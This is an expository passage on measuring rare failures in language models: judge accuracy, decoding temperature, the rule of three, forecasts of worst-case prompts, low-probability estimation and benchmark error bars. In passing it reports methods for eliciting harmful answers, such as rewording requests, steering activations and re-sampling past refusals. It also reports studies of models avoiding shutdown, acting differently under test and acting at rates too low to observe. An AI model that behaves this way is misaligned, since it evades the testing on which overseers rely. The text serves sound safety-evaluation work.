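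Angell and colleagues' test draws 10,000 samples per request, so it needs a far more accurate judge. A judge that randomly mislabeled an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers would mark 63 percent of requests as unsafe even if every answer were harmless. Their judge must have done better than that on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because it flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for that model. If false alarms were no more common with Llama-3.1-8B, they could explain at most a quarter of the 74 percent of requests flagged for that model. This is only a rough check, because models word their refusals differently, which may change how often the judge mislabels them.

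Howard and colleagues labelled answers by majority vote of a panel of three judges, and had three people label 50 of the same answers. The panel matched the human majority on 45. In the other five, the panel labelled the answer a refusal and most of the people did not. The human majority agreed with all 25 of the panel's non-refusal labels, which suggests that the panel rarely mistook a refusal for a non-refusal. However, those 25 answers came from the whole experiment, not specifically from prompts that the model usually refused.

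As another precaution, *The Safety Operator* (2026) runs its judge five times on each answer at temperature zero and takes the majority label. This can remove occasional errors, such as a badly formatted verdict, but it can't correct a judge that consistently misreads an answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a consistent error of this kind, in which some scoring procedures counted incoherent text as harmful because it contained words from the request and no refusal. The reported success rate for unchanged prompts was substantially higher with 100 repetitions than with one response, but it also differed sharply between scoring procedures. When harmful answers are rare, people can read every flagged answer, which is the most direct way to remove false alarms.

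### Whether to fix the temperature at zero

Larsen recommends low temperatures for applications where safety is critical. In the 2024 experiments, greedy decoding cut the baseline Llama model's rate of unsafe answers from 14.4 to 5.2 percent. It also makes faults easier to reproduce and repair. Apart from small variations caused by hardware, it gives the same answer to the same request, so a user cannot get past a refusal by sending the request again.

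Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that identical outputs should not be the goal, since a model defines a distribution over answers and a single fixed answer hides the rest of it. They report that deterministic tests systematically underestimate risk, because rare harmful answers appear only when testers draw many samples and vary the prompts. They would prefer operators to keep the frequencies of different outcomes stable across runs and hardware, so that testers can measure them.

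Greedy decoding also leaves many failures in place. In a calibration run by Broadwater with 100 samples per prompt, the small Google model Gemma 3n failed in 5.5 percent of answers at temperature zero, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1. Choosing zero over 1 would have prevented only about a quarter of the failures, which included incoherent answers as well as harmful ones. If the greedy answer to a prompt is harmful, every user who sends that prompt gets it, whereas sampling would sometimes produce a refusal. Users also word their requests differently, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change q by several orders of magnitude, so a greedy refusal of one wording is weak evidence that the model will refuse the others.

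Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger for testing than for deployment. An operator can serve greedy answers and still sample many times during testing to find the requests on which refusals are fragile. The final safety figures should come from the settings users will get. For commercial models that allow only a temperature of 1, that means repeated sampling.

Operators can also keep refusals stable without giving up sampling elsewhere. Howard and colleagues' program starts each answer with greedy decoding and checks whether it opens like a refusal. If it does, the program returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and samples an answer as usual. At T = 2, between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of refused prompts had at least one non-refusal in ten samples without the program. With it, the share fell to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent. The program added only 2 to 4 percent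 to the median response time for prompts that the model doesn't refuse. The remaining failures occur mainly when the program doesn't detect a refusal because its opening is unfamiliar. The method adds no protection where the greedy answer is already harmful.

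## Rare failures that a test misses, and how they are forecast

A test of 1,000 trials will probably miss a failure that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each trial. The chance that the failure never appears is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. A tester needs about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If people use the system ten million times, this failure will occur about 1,000 times.

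A trial is one prompt from the system's normal use and one sample for that prompt. The chance r that a trial fails is the average elicitation probability over all the prompts in use. As with repeated samples of one prompt, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table gives this detection probability in percent.

| Failure rate r | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials | Expected failures in ten million uses |
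|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 63 | over 99.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

### What a clean record proves

Suppose n trials produce no failure. If the failure rate is r, such a clean record has a probability of (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on r is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent, since any higher rate would produce a clean record even less often. Three lines of algebra give its size:

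1. (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, gives the exact bound as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of trials and α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. The exact bound is 26 percent with ten trials and 2.95 percent with 100, while the rule gives 30 percent and 3 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

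The rule gives the highest failure rate that is plausible given the record, which may be far above the true rate. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of zero, but also with 0.3 percent, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. In surgery, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged doctors to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the rule to set its number of runs. The plan is a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions, to support a claim that an agent does damage less than 1 percent of the time. The exact minimum for that claim is 299 runs, all without damage.

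A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the fault, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose an agent fails only when an outside database is down, which happens on 1 percent of days, and a tester does all 1,000 runs on one day. There is a 99 percent chance that the tester will see no failures. The rule then puts the failure rate below 0.3 percent, although the true rate is 1 percent.

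The rule of three also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a report that none occurred. If a judge recognises only half of all failures, finding none in n trials limits the rate of recognisable failures to 3/n, and therefore the rate of all failures to 6/n. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge does not recognise. The share of failures the judge recognises would then be unknown, so the correction could not be calculated.

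Test trials have to match real use, with the same model, settings, tools and mix of prompts. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some leading models can take an action at a chosen rate too low for a typical evaluation to observe. If that rate is constant, the rule of three still holds, because it allows for any rate up to 3/n after n trials without a failure. But if a model behaves differently in tests than in use, a clean test record puts no limit on its failure rate in use, however many trials were run.

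### Why more samples cannot replace more prompts

A tester with a budget of 10,000 samples could draw one for each of 10,000 prompts or 1,000 for each of ten. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and the others never do, so the overall rate of harmful answers, r, is 1 in 2,000. The test with 10,000 prompts will show at least one harmful answer 99 percent of the time. The test with ten prompts will include a risky one only 1 percent of the time, so it will nearly always show no harmful answers. Applying the rule of three to its 10,000 samples would then give an upper bound of 0.03 percent, which is below the true rate of 0.05 percent.

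If a tester draws k samples for each of m random prompts, the chance of a clean record is

P(no failure) = (average of (1 − q)^k over all prompts)^m

where q is a prompt's elicitation probability. For a fixed total of m × k samples, this chance is lowest at k = 1, so spreading the samples over as many prompts as possible gives the best chance of seeing a failure. The worst case for the tester is that some prompts always fail and the rest never do. Extra samples per prompt then add nothing, and the bound on the failure rate is about 3/m. Without further knowledge of how risk varies between prompts, ten clean prompts cannot exclude a failure rate of 26 percent, even with a million samples each.

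Real prompts differ enormously in how often they get harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests more likely to succeed. For one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer to the original about once in a million samples, but to the riskiest rewording 19 percent of the time. A test with 10,000 samples of the original would find no harmful answers 99 percent of the time. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates yield harmful answers in fewer attempts.

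Repeated samples are still useful for measuring how risky each prompt is. Those measurements are what a forecast needs.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a way to learn more from a test in which nothing went wrong. Two prompts that have both produced only refusals may have elicitation probabilities of 1 percent and one in a billion. The method uses the highest values of q among the tested prompts to predict the highest value among many more prompts from the same source. It has four steps:

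1. Measure q for each of m test prompts. The tester can draw many samples per prompt, or use the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely one particular harmful sentence is.
2. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, let S be the share of test prompts that score at least as high, so that S is 1/m for the highest. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
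4. For n prompts, find the score at which the line reaches S = 1/n. This is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting it back gives the forecast q = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The score can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so a forecast always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the highest q is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. To keep the arithmetic short, draw the line through these two points alone. Written as powers of ten, the probabilities have exponents of −4 and −6. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts has divided the exponent by 1.5, and on a straight line every further tenfold increase does the same:

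| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest q expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. But the forecast is that 100,000 prompts will include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

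The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that, for their scores, it is the Gumbel distribution. The upper tail of that distribution shrinks exponentially, so ln S is a straight line at high scores. They justify this assumption by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. Theory doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, so the evidence for it has to come from how well the forecasts work.

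They forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest q among the n prompts. It shows how effective the most dangerous prompt will be.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts with q above a chosen threshold. In the example, the line reaches q = 10 percent at about 2.6 million prompts, so about one prompt in 2.6 million would exceed that threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets one sample. It equals 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

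Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk and the share of prompts above a threshold are both low. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the worst-query risk is only 0.001 percent, and no prompt exceeds a threshold set higher than that. But the chance of at least one failure across all the prompts is 63 percent. A developer could not reduce that risk much by blocking a few prompts, because it is spread evenly across all of them.

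### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from Anthropic, on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the test scores and extrapolating from it. This method is called the log-normal baseline because it makes −ln q log-normally distributed.

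The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of forecasts, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the line method tends to err on the safe side by predicting too much risk.

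The forecast errors vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of their worst-query forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value. Because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other forecasts must have missed by more than three on average. A developer who makes one forecast doesn't know whether it is one of the close ones.

More test prompts helped the line method much more than the baseline. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line method's average worst-query error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's fell only from 2.4 to 2.3. For behaviour frequency, the baseline's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude. The baseline describes typical prompts, and describing them better doesn't necessarily help with the most extreme ones.

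Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation per prompt. Because real harmful answers can take many forms, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test. They drew 100 to 500 samples per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a certain keyword. The average worst-query error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this range was much easier to predict. With 100 samples, a harmful answer is unlikely to appear unless the prompt's q is at least about 1 percent, which leaves little room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

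Another experiment covered misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 sets of instructions for roles such as sales or medical assistant, and answered questions with one acceptable and one misaligned option. When no instructions in the test had made the misaligned option more likely than the acceptable one, forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.19 orders of magnitude, against 0.28 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over random groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Choosing between two options is also quite different from deciding to act in an open-ended task.

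The forecasts were of modest help in deciding whether a cheap or an expensive prompt-writing model would find a more dangerous prompt on the same budget. They were right in 63 percent of 223 cases, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the more common answer. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

### Where the forecasts can fail

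Only ten points determine the line, so chance has a large effect on it. If the highest q in the example were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7 percent to 0.03 percent. Fitting ten points instead of two makes such swings smaller but doesn't remove them. Averaging forecasts from many separate test sets halved the error for behaviour frequency, but a developer with that many prompts would do better to combine them into one large test set.

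The ten highest scores may also not reach far enough into the tail. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 belongs to a type that the safety training missed, with a q of 90 percent. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98 percent chance of including none of that type, and the other prompts' scores carry no information about it. The Beta-Binomial forecast of pass@k was spoiled by a single exceptional GSM8K question for the same reason.

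Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. This can stop being true after release, as users find new applications and attackers change their prompts in response to the model's answers. The researchers suggest taking test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive.

The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, because a larger check would have cost too much. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by six factors of ten, twice as far as the three they checked. The published method gives no margin of error.

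### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

An accurate forecast needs accurate values of q, and ordinary sampling estimates small values poorly. With k samples, the relative standard error is about 1/√(kq), so reducing it to 10 percent takes about 100/q samples. That is a million samples when q is 1 in 10,000, and about 10¹¹ for a one-in-a-billion event, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Methods that need far fewer samples are called low-probability estimation.

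Importance sampling draws the samples from a second model, the proposal, which produces the rare behaviour more often. It then gives each sample a weight that corrects for the difference:

estimate of q = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/G(yᵢ)

Here P(y) is the probability of output y under the model being tested, G(y) is its probability under the proposal, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Suppose q is 1 in 10,000 and the proposal makes every harmful output 5,000 times as likely. About 50 of 100 samples are then harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is (50 × 1/5,000) / 100, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is 10 percent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need a million samples to match that.

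The method becomes unreliable if the proposal rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful output, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The proposal produces the first kind half the time and the second kind once in a million samples. In 9,999 of 10,000 tests with 100 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining test, it appears with a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 50 percent. The average over all tests is correct, but almost every test gives an estimate that is too low. Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights don't reveal the problem, because the outputs with the largest weights are missing from the sample.

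Angell and colleagues built their proposals by changing the internal activations of the model under test so that harmful answers became more common. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, so they can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as the one in a million for the xenophobia request. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single questions to models without separate reasoning.

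The estimates of q can also be used to forecast results for new prompts. If F is the share of test prompts with q at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has q above it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.99, that chance is 63 percent for 100 prompts. Estimates from 30 percent of the 7,725 reworded requests predicted the results for the other 70 percent well. But the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups, so this is little evidence that the forecast would work for new kinds of request.

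To estimate the probabilities of much rarer events, Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. This method needs no examples of the failure, but it needs a signal to guide the training towards it. Their test events were mostly harmless, such as a certain token appearing somewhere in the output. This choice let them calculate the true probabilities precisely. In each ordinary sample, they added up the probabilities the model gave the token at every step until it first appeared, so even samples without the token contributed information.

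For such events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. On GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 120 million parameters, 95 percent of estimates made with 128 samples each fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, averaged over events rarer than one in ten million. The larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters. A signal for a token is also much easier to specify than one for "the agent deletes important data", so the gain for real safety failures may be smaller.

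### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of likelier ones. It needs a score for how close each case is to the event. A program starts with, say, 1,000 random cases, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and fills the gaps with altered copies that score at least as high. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold. If the event lies beyond six such stages, its probability is

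(1/10) × (1/10) × (1/10) × (1/10) × (1/10) × (1/10) = 1 in 1,000,000

If the copies were independent, 6,000 cases in total would give a standard error of about 23 percent. The same number of ordinary samples would miss the event 99.4 percent of the time. In practice, the copies resemble their originals, which makes the error larger.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared splitting with earlier methods on a benchmark by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. The randomness here lies in the input. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most probable next one. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to 1 in 100,000, and came from running about four billion random inputs through three very small models. The methods failed in different ways:

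- Two forms of importance sampling searched for inputs that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens they often found none and returned an estimate of zero.
- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that n inputs give n² combinations. It treats the parts as independent, which they are not, and it overestimated the rarest probabilities most.
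- Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method works on the activations too. Its estimates centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token.

Which method is best depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu make that choice explicit with a loss function. For a true probability q and an estimate x, the loss is

q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = x

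The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. If ε is negligible, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten has the following loss:

| | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| α = 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |

At α = 1.5, the splitting method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the third. At α = 2, where a tenfold underestimate adds almost five times as much loss as a tenfold overestimate, the decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. A tester who wants to avoid false reassurance could reasonably prefer the decomposition, but should choose α before seeing the results, since α can affect which method has the lowest loss.

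The models had only one to four layers and the inputs were random strings of tokens, so the ranking may not hold for large models and real prompts. The reference values for the rarest events are also uncertain, because four billion inputs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event, which gives a standard error of almost 50 percent.

### Clean records for tasks with several steps

Developers use a similar idea to test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task that it almost never finishes. They divide the task into milestones and test each step separately, starting the agent just before each milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the agent fails all these tests, the safety of the whole task depends on what the agent loses when an attempt goes wrong.

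Suppose a task has four milestones and an agent fails all ten tests at each. If the success probability is the same at every milestone, we can say with 97.5 percent confidence that it is no higher than 8.8 percent. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass all four in a row to complete the task. In 169 attempts at single milestones, a run of four can end in 166 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166 × 0.00006, or about 1 percent.

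If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. Based on the same 40 tests, the risk then stays below 1 percent for only ten attempts. Giving the agent a way to save its work therefore makes the old test results much weaker evidence, even if its skill at each step hasn't changed.

The bound allows for agents that adapt, provided that their chance of passing each milestone never exceeds the chance in the tests, whatever has happened before. Keeping the average chance below that limit isn't enough. Suppose a hidden fault, such as a misconfigured server, makes every step succeed in 5 percent of campaigns, and every step fails in the rest. Tests that start a fresh campaign each time would give a success rate of 5 percent per milestone. For a task with two milestones and saved progress, independent steps would imply a 0.25 percent chance of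 finishing in two attempts, but the true chance is 5 percent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues emphasise that testing from prepared starting points cannot check whether an agent meets this requirement. A developer needs separate evidence that the states an agent reaches in use are no easier than the prepared ones.

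## How many questions and how many samples an evaluation needs

A test score is an estimate, and chance affects it in two ways. The questions are a small selection from all those the testers could have asked, and each answer is one random sample from the model. Repeating the test and averaging the scores reduces the variation from sampling answers, but not the variation from the choice of questions.

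The standard error is the usual measure of how far a score is likely to be from the true value. On a large test, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the score, called the 95 percent confidence interval, contains the true value about 95 percent of the time.

### Separating the two kinds of noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how well the score estimates the average over the whole pool. For n questions with k samples each,

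(standard error)² = (v + w/k) / n

Here v is the variance of the success probability p across questions, and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. A question with p = 0.5 adds the most to w, and a question the model always or never answers correctly adds nothing. Extra samples per question shrink only the term containing w, while extra questions shrink both terms.

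In Miller's example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so v is 1/12 and w is 1/6. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for tests of 198 questions (the size of GPQA Diamond) and 30 questions (the size of one year's AIME).

| Samples per question | 198 questions | 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
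| Unlimited | 2.1 | 5.3 |

A model that scores 50 percent on 30 questions, with one sample each, has a confidence interval from about 32 to 68 percent. Even unlimited samples on those 30 questions would give a less precise result than one sample on each of 198 questions.

More samples per question stop helping once w/k is much smaller than v. In the example, w/k equals v at two samples and is a fifth of v at ten. Drawing at least two samples per question lets a tester estimate v and w separately for a real test. With one sample per question, the tester can estimate only their sum, which is m(1 − m), where m is the average score. The first row of the table therefore holds for any test with an average of 50 percent, however difficulty varies across its questions.

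If new questions cost nothing, a fixed number of samples is best spent on as many questions as possible, with one sample each. Good questions are often expensive, however. Minimising the standard error for a fixed budget gives

k = √( (w/v) × (cost of a new question / cost of a sample) )

With w/v = 2 and a question that costs 50 times as much as a sample, the best number is ten samples per question.

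A developer who only wants to know whether a software change has altered the score on one fixed set of questions doesn't need to generalize to a wider pool and can ignore v. The standard error is then √(w/(nk)), or 2.9 points for 198 questions with one sample each, and it approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

### Why pooled samples give false precision

Ten samples for each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers. A tester who treats them as 1,980 separate questions in the usual formula gets a standard error of √(0.25/1,980), or 1.1 points. The correct figure in the example is 2.2, so the supposed 95 percent interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true value only about 67 percent of the time.

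The pooled formula assumes that each answer carries independent information about the model's skill, but ten answers to the same question mostly show how hard that question is. To correct for this, an evaluator can average the sample scores for each question, then divide the standard deviation of the 198 averages by √198 to get the standard error. The same method works for pass@k and pass^k, with each question's unbiased estimate in place of its average.

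### Why a lower temperature doesn't reduce the noise

Greedy decoding makes w zero, apart from small hardware effects, but using it to get a steadier score can cause problems. Miller gives two examples, both for true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token.

In the first, p is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 at a temperature of 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every p above one half becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. The average is still 50 percent, but v rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one sample per question, the standard error is the same at both temperatures, because the variance that came from sampling answers now comes from differences between questions. However, taking more samples per question can remove up to two thirds of the variance at a temperature of 1, but none at zero.

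In the second example, p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the average score at a temperature of 1 is 66.7 percent. The greedy score is 75 percent, because three quarters of the questions have p above one half. Lowering the temperature raises the score by more than eight points without changing the model, and it increases v about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

A better way to remove the randomness from questions like these is to use the probability of the correct token as the question's score, if the software reports it. The tester then needs no samples. This doesn't work when the model writes a chain of thought first, because the probability of the final token then depends on which chain it wrote. In that case, Miller recommends leaving the temperature unchanged and drawing more samples.

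### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most evaluations are meant to show which of two models is better. If the models answered different questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. If they answered the same questions, part of the noise cancels, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions once each. Both are right on 60, only model A is right on 15, only model B is right on 5, and both are wrong on 20. A scores 75 percent and B scores 65. If we treat the two scores as independent, the ten-point difference has a standard error of 6.4 points, so it could easily be chance. A paired analysis takes the difference on each question, which is 1, 0 or −1, and finds the standard error of the average. This standard error is 4.4 points, so the difference is about 2.3 standard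 errors from zero.

An exact version of this test uses only the 20 questions on which the models disagree. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4 percent of the time.

Pairing helps more when each question has several samples. For 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of one third between the two models' success probabilities, the standard errors of the difference are:

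| Samples per question from each model | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The randomness in one model's answers is unrelated to the randomness in the other's, so pairing cannot cancel it. When each model answers each question only once, this randomness makes up most of the noise. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation, because readers cannot work these out from two separate scores.

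### How many questions detect a three-point difference

Power analysis answers this question before anyone runs the test. The tester chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, d, and how often the test should detect it. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time when the models are equal and notice a real difference of size d at least 80 percent of the time. These two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and together they give

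n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (u + w₁/k + w₂/k) / d²

where u is the variance of the difference between the models' success probabilities, and w₁ and w₂ are the two models' values of w.

With evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of one third, u is 1/9. (Miller uses this value but gives the correlation as 0.5, which would make u 1/12.) Miller first leaves out the randomness of the answers, which gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² = 969 questions for a three-point difference, and concludes that a new test should have at least 1,000. That figure suits tests scored with token probabilities. When models write out their answers, w₁ and w₂ are 1/6 each, and the requirement is higher:

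| Samples per question from each model | Questions needed | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 3,876 |
| 4 | 1,696 | 6,784 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 12,600 |
| Unlimited | 969 | Unlimited |

The formula can also give the smallest difference that a test would reliably detect. For the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, this is about 13 points with one sample per question, under eight with ten samples, and 6.6 with unlimited samples. Under these assumptions, the test can't reliably detect a three-point lead, however many samples are taken.

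Closely related models, such as two versions of the same model, are an exception because the same questions are usually hard for both. If the correlation is 0.9, u falls to 1/60, and nearly all the noise comes from sampling. The evaluation still needs 3,052 questions with one sample each, but only 436 with ten samples each. A developer comparing successive training runs can therefore gain a lot from repeated samples, while someone comparing models from different companies usually needs more questions.

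### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume independent questions, but many tests include related ones, such as several questions about one passage, one question translated into several languages, or many tasks from one software project. If a passage is hard to follow, the model will tend to get several of the questions about it wrong.

Clustered standard errors account for similarity between questions in the same group by adding up the products of their deviations from the average score. When two questions in a group both score above average, or both below, the product is positive and widens the confidence interval. Miller applied clustered standard errors to Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the naive figure of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics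 questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.62 instead of 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two figures differed by only 10 percent.

Miller's invented comparison of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows how pairing and grouping can change a verdict. Positive differences favour Galleon.

| Test | Questions | Difference (points) | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
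| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 in 250 groups | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests, and by larger margins than Galleon's lead on MATH, but only Galleon's lead is clearly more than chance. If the analyst had ignored the groups in MGSM, the standard error on that test would have been about 1.0, and Dreadnought's lead there would also have seemed clearly more than chance.

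A simple formula from survey research predicts the cost of grouping. If each group has g questions and the correlation between questions in the same group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (g − 1)ρ

which survey researchers call the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this on real results. The first test was GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of a set of grade-school problems into a template and fills in different names and numbers. A small Qwen mathematics model answered each problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems, with 16 of the 64 answers to each, and measured how much the average score varied from test to test.

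| Composition of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score (points) | How often a naive 95 percent interval held the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% |

The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten problems per template is 7.7. A hundred such problems are about as informative as 13 independent ones. The measured spread grew even more than the formula predicts, mainly because a draw of 100 templates includes a large part of the 250 available and so varies unusually little. When Qiu corrected for the limited number of templates, the predictions were almost exact.

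Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Among 129 publicly submitted systems, the project a task came from typically explained only about 3 percent of the variance in a system's results. Even so, a test of 40 tasks from two projects had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random, so it was about as precise as a test of 26 random tasks. Results from ten earlier systems predicted this increase in standard deviation to within a few percent for a typical new system, so a tester can use public data to plan a smaller test.

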